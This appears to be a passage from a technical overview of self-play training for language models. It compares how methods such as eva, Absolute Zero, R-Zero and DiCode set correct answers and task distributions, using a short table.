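Some researchers base questions on real documents. Li and colleagues mention document collections as one way to ground self-play and cite *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), whose subtitle describes self-play in corpus environments. A document can supply an answer that does not depend on the student's vote, provided the question is clear and the document is correct. The topics also come from real texts, but their mix may differ from what users ask about, and selecting questions by difficulty would change that mix again.

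| Method | What decides the right answer | What decides how often each kind of task occurs |
|---|---|---|
| eva | a reward model | the generator, with 20% original prompts |
| *Absolute Zero* | running the program | the generator |
| R-Zero | the student's majority vote | the generator |
| Questions from documents | the document | the collection and any later selection |
| DiCode | the game's code | the generator, with 20% of steps in the original game |

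Only DiCode trains directly on its target distribution, and it does so for only a fifth of its steps. It can do this because its target is a single game. Ye and colleagues write that a generator could try to match the true distribution of prompts if that distribution were known. They assume it is unknown, so they use minimax regret instead.
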